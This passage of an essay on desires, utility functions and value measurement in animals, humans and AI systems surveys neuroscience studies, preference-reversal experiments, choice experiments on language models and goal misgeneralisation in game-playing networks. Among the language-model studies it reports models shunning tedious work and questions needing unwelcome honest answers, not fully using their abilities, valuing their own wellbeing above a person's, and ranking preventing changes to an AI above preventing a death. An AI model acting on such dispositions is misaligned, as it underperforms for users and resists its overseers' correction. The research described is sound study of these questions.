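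People may still form habits but override them when they are paying attention. The three-day group did say more often that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. Tricomi's volunteers were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made overriding harder. Three days may also be too short to form a habit, since one diary study found that it takes 66 days on average.

Later work hasn't produced a reliable method. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also found no effect of repetition. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes another unsuccessful test, in which pressing starts to prevent the reward. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that a test can also detect habit where there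 is none, because people who still want the outcome a little will seem to act from habit if the experimenter doesn't make it unattractive enough.

Two other findings that de Wit and colleagues discuss fit shard theory better. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat more of it there even when it was stale, but the habit made no difference in a meeting room. In other experiments, a picture associated with popcorn made people favour the key that earned popcorn even when they were full of popcorn. Without the picture, the same people took account of being full. So whether a person acts on a goal or on a trigger can depend on something as small as a picture.

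### Juice on a common scale

A rat can want pellets without having a utility function. To have one, it would need to value pellets, water, rest and safety on a single scale that settled what it did when they conflicted. Neuroscientists have looked for such values in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes.

The best-known evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple. If we call a drop of apple one unit, a drop of grape is worth three, and the monkey should take one drop of grape over two of apple. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons while monkeys made choices like this, and in 2006 they reported neurons whose activity varied with these values, regardless of which side each juice was on or which movement the monkey made to choose it.

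*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) describes three groups of cells distinguished in this line of research. "Offer value" cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen juice" cells indicate which juice the monkey picks, and "chosen value" cells track the value of the juice it picks. In the example above, a chosen value cell should respond equally to one drop of grape and three of apple. This equal response is the clearest sign of a common scale, but it reflects the output of the decision. Offer value cells represent the input, but each responds to only one juice, so its activity could reflect the amount of that juice rather than its value.

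Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain doesn't normally compute economic value, though they allow that it can when it has to. By "value" they mean a single number for a thing's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on what else is available. Choosing between an orange and a car doesn't require such a number, because a very thirsty person needs the orange and someone with a long way to go needs the car. People looking for a flat can compare rents, pick the cheapest if the difference is large, and otherwise compare sizes. Rules like these predict many actual choices, including some inconsistent ones.

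Much of their case is about what recordings of neurons can show. Anything that affects choice will be correlated with value, including attention and preparation for movement. In one early experiment, neurons responded to the same juice weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse, which looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. As value rises, some orbitofrontal neurons become more active and some less, but most show no relation to it. In an experiment with only three or four options, neurons that merely identify the options would produce this pattern by chance.

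Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test based on addition. If neurons represent amounts of value, then two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, should produce about the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had tried this.

In an experiment with bundles of two juices, some neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex responded alike to bundles that had different contents but that the monkeys liked equally. This is hard to explain if the neurons only identify what is on offer. Defenders of value neurons also have an answer to the objection that these cells' responses change with the alternatives. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes how offer value cells adjust to the range available. A cell that fires at its highest rate for two drops when two is the most on offer will fire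 at about half that rate for two drops when the most is four. Without correction, this would make monkeys care less about a juice whenever larger amounts of it became available, but their preferences stayed the same. Some later stage must therefore correct for the range, and values could remain stable despite the adjustment.

There is also causal evidence. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports a causal link, and the later work on value comparison found that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the values of the offers. Results in rodents suggest that the region does not directly drive choice. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) concerns only one part of the region, but another experiment with rats found that value signals there help the animal learn but do not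 directly drive its choices. The dispute remains open, and the answer may vary by species and by part of the region.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn policies directly. An actor-critic algorithm has two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward to expect from a situation and an actor that selects actions. When an action turns out better than predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four levers give one, two, three and three drops of juice. The actor's tendencies to pull them may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always pulls the third lever, and no other policy would get more juice, but its tendencies don't encode that the fourth lever gives just as much or that the second gives more than the first.

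People sometimes choose as if they had learned this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, volunteers learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. When they then had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to pick the losing one, although it could never win and the other could never lose. They seem to have given more weight to its being the better option in its own pair than to its actual value.

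But learned tendencies can't explain how the moderately trained rats behave. A rat that had learned only a tendency to press would keep pressing after the pellets had made it ill, until pressing itself had bad results. To stop at once, a rat has to represent what pressing leads to and how attractive that outcome now is. It could do this without valuing pellets, water and sleep on a single numerical scale. The evidence for particular desires is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a single utility function underlying them.

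### One gambler, two rankings

If people had a stored value for each option, different ways of asking about it should give the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, showed that the rankings often differ. In three experiments, 261 male undergraduates chose between pairs of bets and later priced each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one.

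Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about his answers to these two bets:

| | Win | Lose | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points, 11 chances in 36 | 150 points, 25 chances in 36 | about 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 400 points, 35 chances in 36 | 100 points, 1 chance in 36 | about 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose B over A all three times. If his bids measure what the bets are worth to him, he is open to a money pump. He would swap A for B, sell B for 400 points, and buy A back for 500, leaving him with A again but 100 fewer points.

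This probably happens because people answer the two questions with different calculations. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose, they give more weight to the odds. Eye-tracking supports this, since people look more at the probabilities when they choose and more at the amounts when they set a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the result in Las Vegas, so it is not limited to students in laboratories.

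Lichtenstein and Slovic later concluded that people construct many preferences when asked for them. Someone who believes in stored utilities could reply that the student has one true ranking, which bidding distorts. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, behaviour alone can't separate his values from the faults in his planning, but the reply needs a reason to treat choosing as more faithful than bidding. In any case, the student wanted points throughout, but he seems to have lacked a fixed rate of exchange between a good chance and a large prize, much as the child lacks one between juice and play.

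### Did evolution build desires?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny reached a similar position for different reasons in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). He thinks evolution gave some animals states much like beliefs, but doubts that it gave them states much like desires. In *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), Spurrett sets out Sterelny's argument and replies to it.

Sterelny starts with animals that respond to a single cue. A cockroach runs when hairs on its body detect a puff of air. Responding to one cue takes little processing, but other animals can exploit it. Predatory fireflies copy the flashes of another species and eat the males that come looking for a mate. A reed warbler has a harder problem, because cuckoo eggs look like its own. To identify them, it combines the egg's size, colour and shape with timing and whether it has recently seen a cuckoo nearby. Once an animal pools many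 cues about one fact, and can use that fact in many actions, it has something close to a belief.

Sterelny argues that desires don't face the same pressure. The parts of one body all benefit from its survival, so they don't gain by deceiving each other. A signal such as thirst can therefore be simple and reliable, and a fixed ranking of drives can settle most conflicts between them. He asks what an animal would gain by acting on a preference about drinks when it could just act on thirst. He accepts that humans, and perhaps a few other species, also have preferences that represent goals, with chess and bridge as the clearest cases. But he doesn't think there is "even a rough mapping" between the preferences we ascribe to people and the states that control what they do.

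The devaluation results are a problem for Sterelny if he means to exclude rats. According to Spurrett, Sterelny seems to accept a distinction between creatures of habit and agents that are sensitive to the value of an action's consequences, and moderately trained rats are of the second kind. Sterelny could answer that illness changes how the rat reacts to pellets without giving it anything as rich as a goal. He would still have to explain how the changed reaction affects the rat's lever pressing.

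Spurrett's own reply begins with signals inside the body, which can be honest and still ambiguous. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors that evolved to detect sugar. Sensing temperature requires combining signals from different receptors, which are spread unevenly. The nose, for example, has about eight cold receptors for every warmth receptor. Even an animal with perfect information about its needs would have to choose what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle or move, and these options differ in how much energy they use and how likely the animal is to meet a predator.

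Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that a common currency helps with such choices. An animal that always ranked water above food would pass up a large meal for a single drop of water. If it represents both in the same units, along with the danger of each trip, it can take the meal when it is hungry enough. The currency has to be abstract because an animal is sometimes short of calories and sometimes short of water or time. Spurrett claims that evolution will tend to favour a common currency where the gains outweigh the drawbacks of the extra machinery, but he doesn't claim that it is the only way to choose well.

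Spurrett defends something more modest than desire. A preference in his sense represents the value of an action in a situation, and it needn't be conscious or represent a goal. He also expects real preferences to be patchy. An animal might rank foods in detail but switch from eating to fleeing by a simple threshold, and different parts of its brain might use rough copies of its preferences that disagree. He expects many decisions to bypass the common scale, so his view is closer to Hayden and Niv's than a summary of either would suggest.

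Spurrett thinks that an animal that can learn from reward must have preferences, and that bees, crabs and octopuses probably do. The actor with four levers learned from reward without ranking all the available actions by value, so it is a counterexample if preferences require such a ranking. Spurrett could reply that the critic predicts reward in a single quantity, but the simplest form of REINFORCE has no critic.

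Another account of why evolution might produce desires is closer to the arguments about networks. Schulz (2013), in *The benefits of rule following*, suggests that an animal with desires can work from general rules instead of memorising what to do in each of many situations. This resembles the claim that a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of turns. Both arguments depend on how varied the situations are and how much effort it takes to apply the rules.

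### From brains to networks

The point about learning without values applies directly to AI, because developers use algorithms that learn this way. They can also discard the critic after training and keep only the actor. A network trained by reward therefore need not contain a number for how good each action is, even if monkey brains turn out to contain one.

Developers can use the devaluation test too. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to fetch red boxes because they hold the parts its owner needs. We could show it that the red boxes are now empty, keep its weights fixed so that further training can't remove the behaviour, and see whether it still fetches them. If it does, we would have to check that it had registered that the boxes were empty, just as experimenters check that a volunteer no longer wants popcorn. The test is harder to interpret with a language model, because telling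 the model that an outcome no longer matters also tells it what the user wants. A change in behaviour might therefore show only that it follows instructions.

The rat experiments are weaker support for shard theory's claim that reinforcement creates desires. Eating the pellets taught the rats how good pellets were, and pressing the lever taught them how to get some, but both lessons built on a hunger they had before training, whereas a network starts training with no appetite. We also can't use the number of sessions that turns a rat's action into a habit to estimate how much training would do the same to a network. At most, the rats that kept their goals when they had two responses to choose between give us a reason to compare networks trained on narrow tasks with networks trained on varied ones.

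The evolutionary arguments apply least well to AI systems. Sterelny thinks simple drives are enough because signals from within a body are reliable. That reason doesn't apply to an AI assistant, which learns what it is supposed to achieve from users and documents, some of which are misleading. Spurrett's argument requires an agent that has to meet competing needs with one body, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a network at once.

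Human desire may not be a single kind of thing, either. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes goal states from desires that involve pleasure or displeasure, though many philosophers confuse the two. He thinks these desires play a part in nearly all human decisions. A network could have goal states without any such desires.

Preference reversals suggest that measuring a network's preferences in only one way could mislead us. Lichtenstein and Slovic would have found a consistent preference for Bet B if they had only asked the student to choose, and an equally consistent preference for Bet A if they had only asked for prices.

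## Choice experiments on language models

Students pricing bets for Lichtenstein and Slovic would eventually get tired, but a language model can answer the same question thousands of times. If each question starts a new conversation, the model has no record of its earlier answers and can't match new ones to them. Since 2025 researchers have used this method to test whether a utility function fits language models' choices.

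In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select only about 9,000, favoring pairs that the model seemed to prefer about equally and outcomes that had come up rarely.

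### From answers to utilities

The models didn't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted what statisticians call a Thurstonian model. In this model an outcome has no single fixed utility. Each time the question comes up, its utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

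P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the fit gives lower poverty a mean of 0.9 and receiving $500,000 a mean of 0.3, each with a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the language model should choose lower poverty Φ(0.6), or 73%, of the time. With variances of 0.08, the same means would give Φ(1.5), or 93%. The fitted means and variances also predict untested choices. If the kayak has a mean of −0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose lower poverty over the kayak 90% of the time.

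Predictions like this last one are the main test of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted the preferred outcome in 92% of the pairs they had held back, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. As models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge rose, accuracy increased and circular preferences, like those of the drinker in the money pump, became rarer. In the largest models, circular preferences appeared in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled.

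More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when the question gave no odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

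These results rule out the idea that the answers are noise, but they are harder to interpret when a model has no strong preference. In such cases, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed there, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then fit the other choices much better. This supports their interpretation, but a habit of answering with one letter could also override a weak preference and produce the same pattern.

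### Ten lives for one

The most widely repeated result concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about saving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

"Utility Engineering" calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility to a model as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

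Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest difference in utility becomes a large exchange rate. If two countries share a slope a of 0.3 and their curves are 0.69 apart, the exchange rate is e^(0.69/0.3), or 10. With the same gap and variances of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 75% of the time. Widening the gap by 0.1 would raise the exchange rate from 10 to 14.

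Olli Järviniemi cautioned against reading the result as a trade-off that GPT-4o would actually make. Someone who heard the claim without knowing the method might expect the model to advise sacrificing several Americans for each Japanese person saved in a war, apply a tenfold weight when comparing charities, or accept ten times as many accidental deaths among a company's American staff. Simulations could test all of these predictions, but the researchers only asked a model which of two descriptions it preferred and then fitted curves to the answers. Järviniemi thought this provided very little evidence for the stronger claims.

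The question also doesn't say what happens to the people in the other option, so a model might treat the two descriptions as pieces of news and choose the more welcome one, without supposing that anyone dies as a result. When one reader repeated part of the experiment and stated in each option that the other group would die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. The paper's first author replied that the question was meant to compare pieces of news against a normal background, and that exchange rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. This is a fair defence of the fitted utilities, but it also means that "ten lives for one" describes them poorly.

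### Improving one option a step at a time

If you prefer a decent generator to a kayak, you should also prefer an excellent generator to a kayak. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. People revised the unclear ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the steps had an unmistakable order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

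Each model then compared every step with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times. For each ladder and alternative, this gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. Rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% pass this test. If the fifth rate were 48%, the curve would fail because the fourth rate is 50%.

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves passed. Pass rates ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. So a model can prefer the fifth step to the fourth when comparing them directly, yet choose the fourth more often than the fifth when each is compared with a kayak. This resembles the gambler who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

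A curve fails if it dips anywhere in seven steps. If a model's true win rates rose evenly from 20% to 80% and chance affected each of its 20 answers independently, fewer than three in ten of its curves would pass, even though its preferences were perfectly ordered. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero, so most of the dips probably reflect differences in how the models respond to each wording. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a step's position on its ladder helped to predict choices they had held back, so the models were sensitive to the improvements.

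However, a flat curve also passes the test. A model that always preferred saving a life to receiving a mug would pass with seven rates of 100%, regardless of how it ranked the steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had especially flat curves. With reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Its score may be high partly because the ladder was too short to change some of its choices.

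Reasoning made a large difference in one family of models, as the share of curves that passed shows:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle one beat the largest either way. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. But the gains from reasoning were small in two of the other models, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less consistent.

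They also suggest that models are least coherent where people disagree, because the training text contains that disagreement. Curves about life and species passed far more often than curves about religion or personal freedom. The idea is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom, so quirks in a few ladders could have caused the difference.

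### The same choice in a different job

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the utilities they measured stayed stable when they translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spelling and phrasing, or put a long stretch of unrelated programming material before the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the model's task. They asked five models to make the same choices with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason at some length within the task before choosing. About half of the more than 1.2 million choices were among 50 outcomes concerning human lives, money, animals, world events, AI systems' access to resources, and the model's own future, and the rest were between countries.

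The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Saving a life stayed above receiving money, and receiving money stayed above debt. Rankings shifted more within these groups, and on average 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

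Exchange rates between outcomes changed more across contexts than the order of the outcomes did. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 3 in both a news article and a Reddit post, while gaining $1 million has a utility of 1 in the article and 2 in the post. Preventing the death ranks higher in both, but it is worth three times as much as the money in the article and only 1.5 times as much in the post, so the exchange rate differs by a factor of two. In the experiment, for the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. The factor was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

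Taking the largest and smallest of five measurements makes the spread look wide, and some of that spread would appear even if context had no effect. The typical shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. But context clearly had more effect than rewording in the part of the experiment on countries, where models judged, for example, which of two countries had the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30.

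Asking the question with no task, as earlier experiments did, is itself a context with its own effects, not an average of the other contexts. Its results were further from the rest than those of any other context except Reddit. All five models ranked rich northern countries higher, relative to southern ones, with no task than they did on average.

These shifts may reflect what suits each piece of writing rather than a change in what the model prefers. A ghostwriter can pick one example for a newspaper and another for a teenager's video without changing her mind about anything. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. The distinction may matter little in practice to someone who relies on the model's choices while it does a job, but it matters a good deal to a realist, who could say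 that the model has one stable desire, to write what the user wants, and that this desire explains all five sets of answers.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In all these experiments, the model's choice has no consequences. It never receives a kayak, and nobody lives or dies because of its answer. By contrast, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose.

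In the first of three experiments, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 20 items or 40. Half the tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and the rest were creative, such as writing crossword clues or inventing metaphors. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of text. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models, although those that reason at length tend to write more in general.

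Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion and argue that developers have no reason to want it, since many users would like AI to take over this kind of work. But a model trained to give correct answers might avoid converting a list of 160 temperatures because it could get any of them wrong, whereas no metaphor is strictly wrong. One could test between these explanations by offering the model a long, dull task that is impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word repeatedly.

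In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, a question-and-answer website. For the rest, Wang and colleagues let models write about whatever they chose and then composed questions that would elicit similar pieces. Nearly every model preferred this second kind, and all of them tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgements or recommendations. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features held equal, models would choose such a question over an ordinary one only about 14% of the time.

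The third experiment used tasks from 44 occupations. Scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest, but the models' choices differed more than they had for questions.

Economists pay volunteers according to their choices to give them a reason to choose what they really prefer. Having to do the chosen task serves the same purpose here, but it gives a model a reason only if the model already cares which task it does. The design therefore can't show that models care, but it does show that they have a disposition that affects what they go on to do, which answers about kayaks can't show. Wang and colleagues claim only this, since they use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another.

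### Does coherence rise with capability?

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend. Wang and colleagues' results fall in between. On the questions, circular preferences became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models and −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed. On the occupational tasks, leaving those models out weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

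Much of the disagreement probably comes from how far apart the options are in utility. Suppose three outcomes are ordered by utility and spaced widely enough that a model picks the better of two neighbours 98% of the time. If we ask about each pair once, the Thurstonian formula implies a circular preference in about 0.04% of cases. If the outcomes are closer together, so that the model picks the better neighbour only 58% of the time, the figure rises to 23%, even though the model's noise hasn't changed. Coin tosses would give 25%. Three outcomes drawn from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes will often be far apart, whereas the steps of a ladder are close together by design.

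The tests also differ in strictness. A circular preference requires three conflicting choices, while a seven-step curve fails the test if it dips once. Ajayi and colleagues' looser measures gave more favourable results, since a curve that never falls could account for 93% of the variation in a typical set of win rates. Mazeika and colleagues also included models with as few as half a billion weights, and a trend that starts with models this weak could level off among stronger ones. The effect of size is hard to isolate, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this training itself makes preferences more coherent.

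Whether models have to act on their choices seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues required models to act, and on one of their two sets of materials they still found the trend that Mazeika and colleagues had found. The difference between the two sets was the tasks.

In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model's choices depended least on context and Claude Sonnet 4.6's depended most. This is compatible with a rise in coherence, because a capable model may choose more consistently within each context and also respond more to the difference between a school essay and a Reddit post. For someone who wants to predict what the model will do in a new job, its sensitivity to context could matter more than its consistency within each one.

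### Saying, choosing and trying

Language models' stated values, like people's, often differ from their actions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. Wang and colleagues also criticise an experiment by Gu, Wang and Han that compared a general question about sacrificing one person to save five with a story in which the model controls the trolley. Both versions are hypothetical, so the experiment compares two kinds of statement.

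The size of the gap depends partly on which answers the experimenter allows. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), when 24 models could say that they had no preference between two values, the values they did favour matched their forced choices in dilemmas much better. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, they declined often enough that the match fell to around zero or below. Thornley's household robot has no preference between mending the roof and painting the fence, but if we forced it to pick one, we would record a preference anyway. Forcing language models to choose may likewise create some of the order that researchers find in their choices.

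One might expect a model to work harder for something it wants. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' performance by offering them outcomes they had said they preferred, and found no reliable effect. This result counts against treating the fitted utilities as strong desires. The evidence is weaker if the models didn't believe the offers or were already trying as hard as they could.

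In 2025, Everitt and colleagues measured effort more directly, as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They tested abilities separately on small subtasks, worked out how well a model would do on the full task if it used them fully, and compared this with its actual performance. Suppose a model has to find the cheapest of ten flights. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and tests of the model's ability to look up and compare prices suggest that it could succeed 90% of the time. If it succeeds 50% of the time, it has made half of the possible improvement over guessing. A weaker model that succeeds 40% of the time, when 40% is the most it could manage, is less successful but uses its abilities fully.

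Everitt and colleagues applied this approach to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using tasks that required gathering information, sustained mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, differed from its raw performance, and changed only moderately when it was prompted to try harder. The consistency suggests that the scores reflect a lasting feature of each model. The models dated from early 2025, and agents that now finish day-long programming jobs may well score higher.

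A realist could explain the shortfall by a competing desire, such as an aversion to tedious checking. An eliminativist could say that the model runs through the steps its training made habitual in such situations and then stops. We could test these explanations by varying what the extra checks involve. If the model skips dull checks but makes interesting ones that take just as long, that supports the realist's explanation.

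### One scale or many dispositions

If a network contains a value scale, meaning a number for each outcome that it uses in every choice, its choices should be mostly transitive, and utilities fitted to some pairs of outcomes should predict its choices between others. A new context might also influence the network, changing its choices between outcomes with similar values but not the broad ranking.

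Now suppose the network has no such scale, only a separate disposition for each kind of writing it learned from. Newspapers, school essays and Reddit posts disagree about many things, but nearly all of them treat a nuclear war as worse than owing $100. The dispositions would therefore agree about extreme outcomes but differ about those in between. Each could also be transitive, because a model that was only predicting what a typical writer would prefer could still rank outcomes consistently. We might expect a correlation of 0.96 between contexts, with exchange rates that shift by a factor of two or more, whether or not the network has such a scale.

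Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suggest that this is because their training data overlap. This similarity doesn't settle whether the models have utility scales or sets of dispositions, since the same data could have made either similar across models. A behaviourist about utility could leave that question open and use whichever description predicts better. At present, that description would have to include the context.

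Retraining could help separate the two. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another model played people with profiles drawn from the US census. Llama's agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that the answers aren't stored separately for each pair. But all the questions drew on the same 373 outcomes, so the held-out questions mostly recombined outcomes Llama had seen in training. They also had the same format as the training questions.

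A stronger test would train the model only on choices made in news articles, for instance to give animals more weight, and then examine its choices in video scripts and among tasks it must then carry out. If a single scale lies behind all these choices, the model should give animals more weight in all of them. A change confined to news articles would strengthen the case for separate dispositions. Even a change everywhere could come from training that altered several dispositions at once, and ruling that out would require finding the scale inside the network and altering it. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step by training probes to predict the fitted utilities from a model's activations.

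## Looking inside networks trained to play games

Finding a value scale inside a language model is hard because its computation runs through billions of weights. Networks that play simple games are far smaller, and their whole environment fits on a screen. Researchers can move a target, change a single number inside the network, and see where the agent goes.

### Coins, keys and yellow lines

A network shows goal misgeneralisation when, in new situations, it competently pursues something other than what its designers meant to teach it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in networks trained by reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used video games with randomly generated levels, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising one route.

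The earlier example of a network that learned to go right instead of collecting a coin comes from one of these games, CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the network still avoided enemies and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, so it had kept its skills and only its destination was wrong. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the network collect coins wherever they were placed.

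Networks trained on other games made other mistakes. One learned to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect every key, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Another network learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it was then given a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

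*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the last network's apparent preference for colour over shape to how it detects the target. A screen image has separate red, green and blue layers, and the networks had arbitrarily come to rely on one of them. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so a network that relies on the green layer will detect a yellow gem and miss a red line, which would explain its apparent preference.

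CoinRun also shows that an actor and a critic can learn different things from the same reward. The critic predicted the most reward near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its predictions. The experimenters then built levels where the character could walk through the end wall. The critic still gave its highest value just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it all 114 times. Treating the critic's values as the network's utilities would have led to the wrong prediction that the character would stop there.

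Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, because a network can misgeneralise without searching for anything. To find out what such a network contains, researchers had to examine its internals.

### When does the mouse go to the cheese?

Langosco and colleagues had also trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner square for the first network, somewhere in the top right 2×2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15×15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the 5×5 network, which has 3.5 million weights, in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

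Sometimes the mouse went to the cheese and sometimes it went towards the corner. In certain mazes it reached neither. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner divide at some square. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese gave the right answer 71.4% of the time. A statistical model raised this to 82.4%, removing nearly two-fifths of the errors, with just three features:

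- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the dividing square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the dividing square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to choose the cheese when any of these was larger. The network sees the whole maze at every step, so the mouse can't have been going to the corner to look for hidden cheese.

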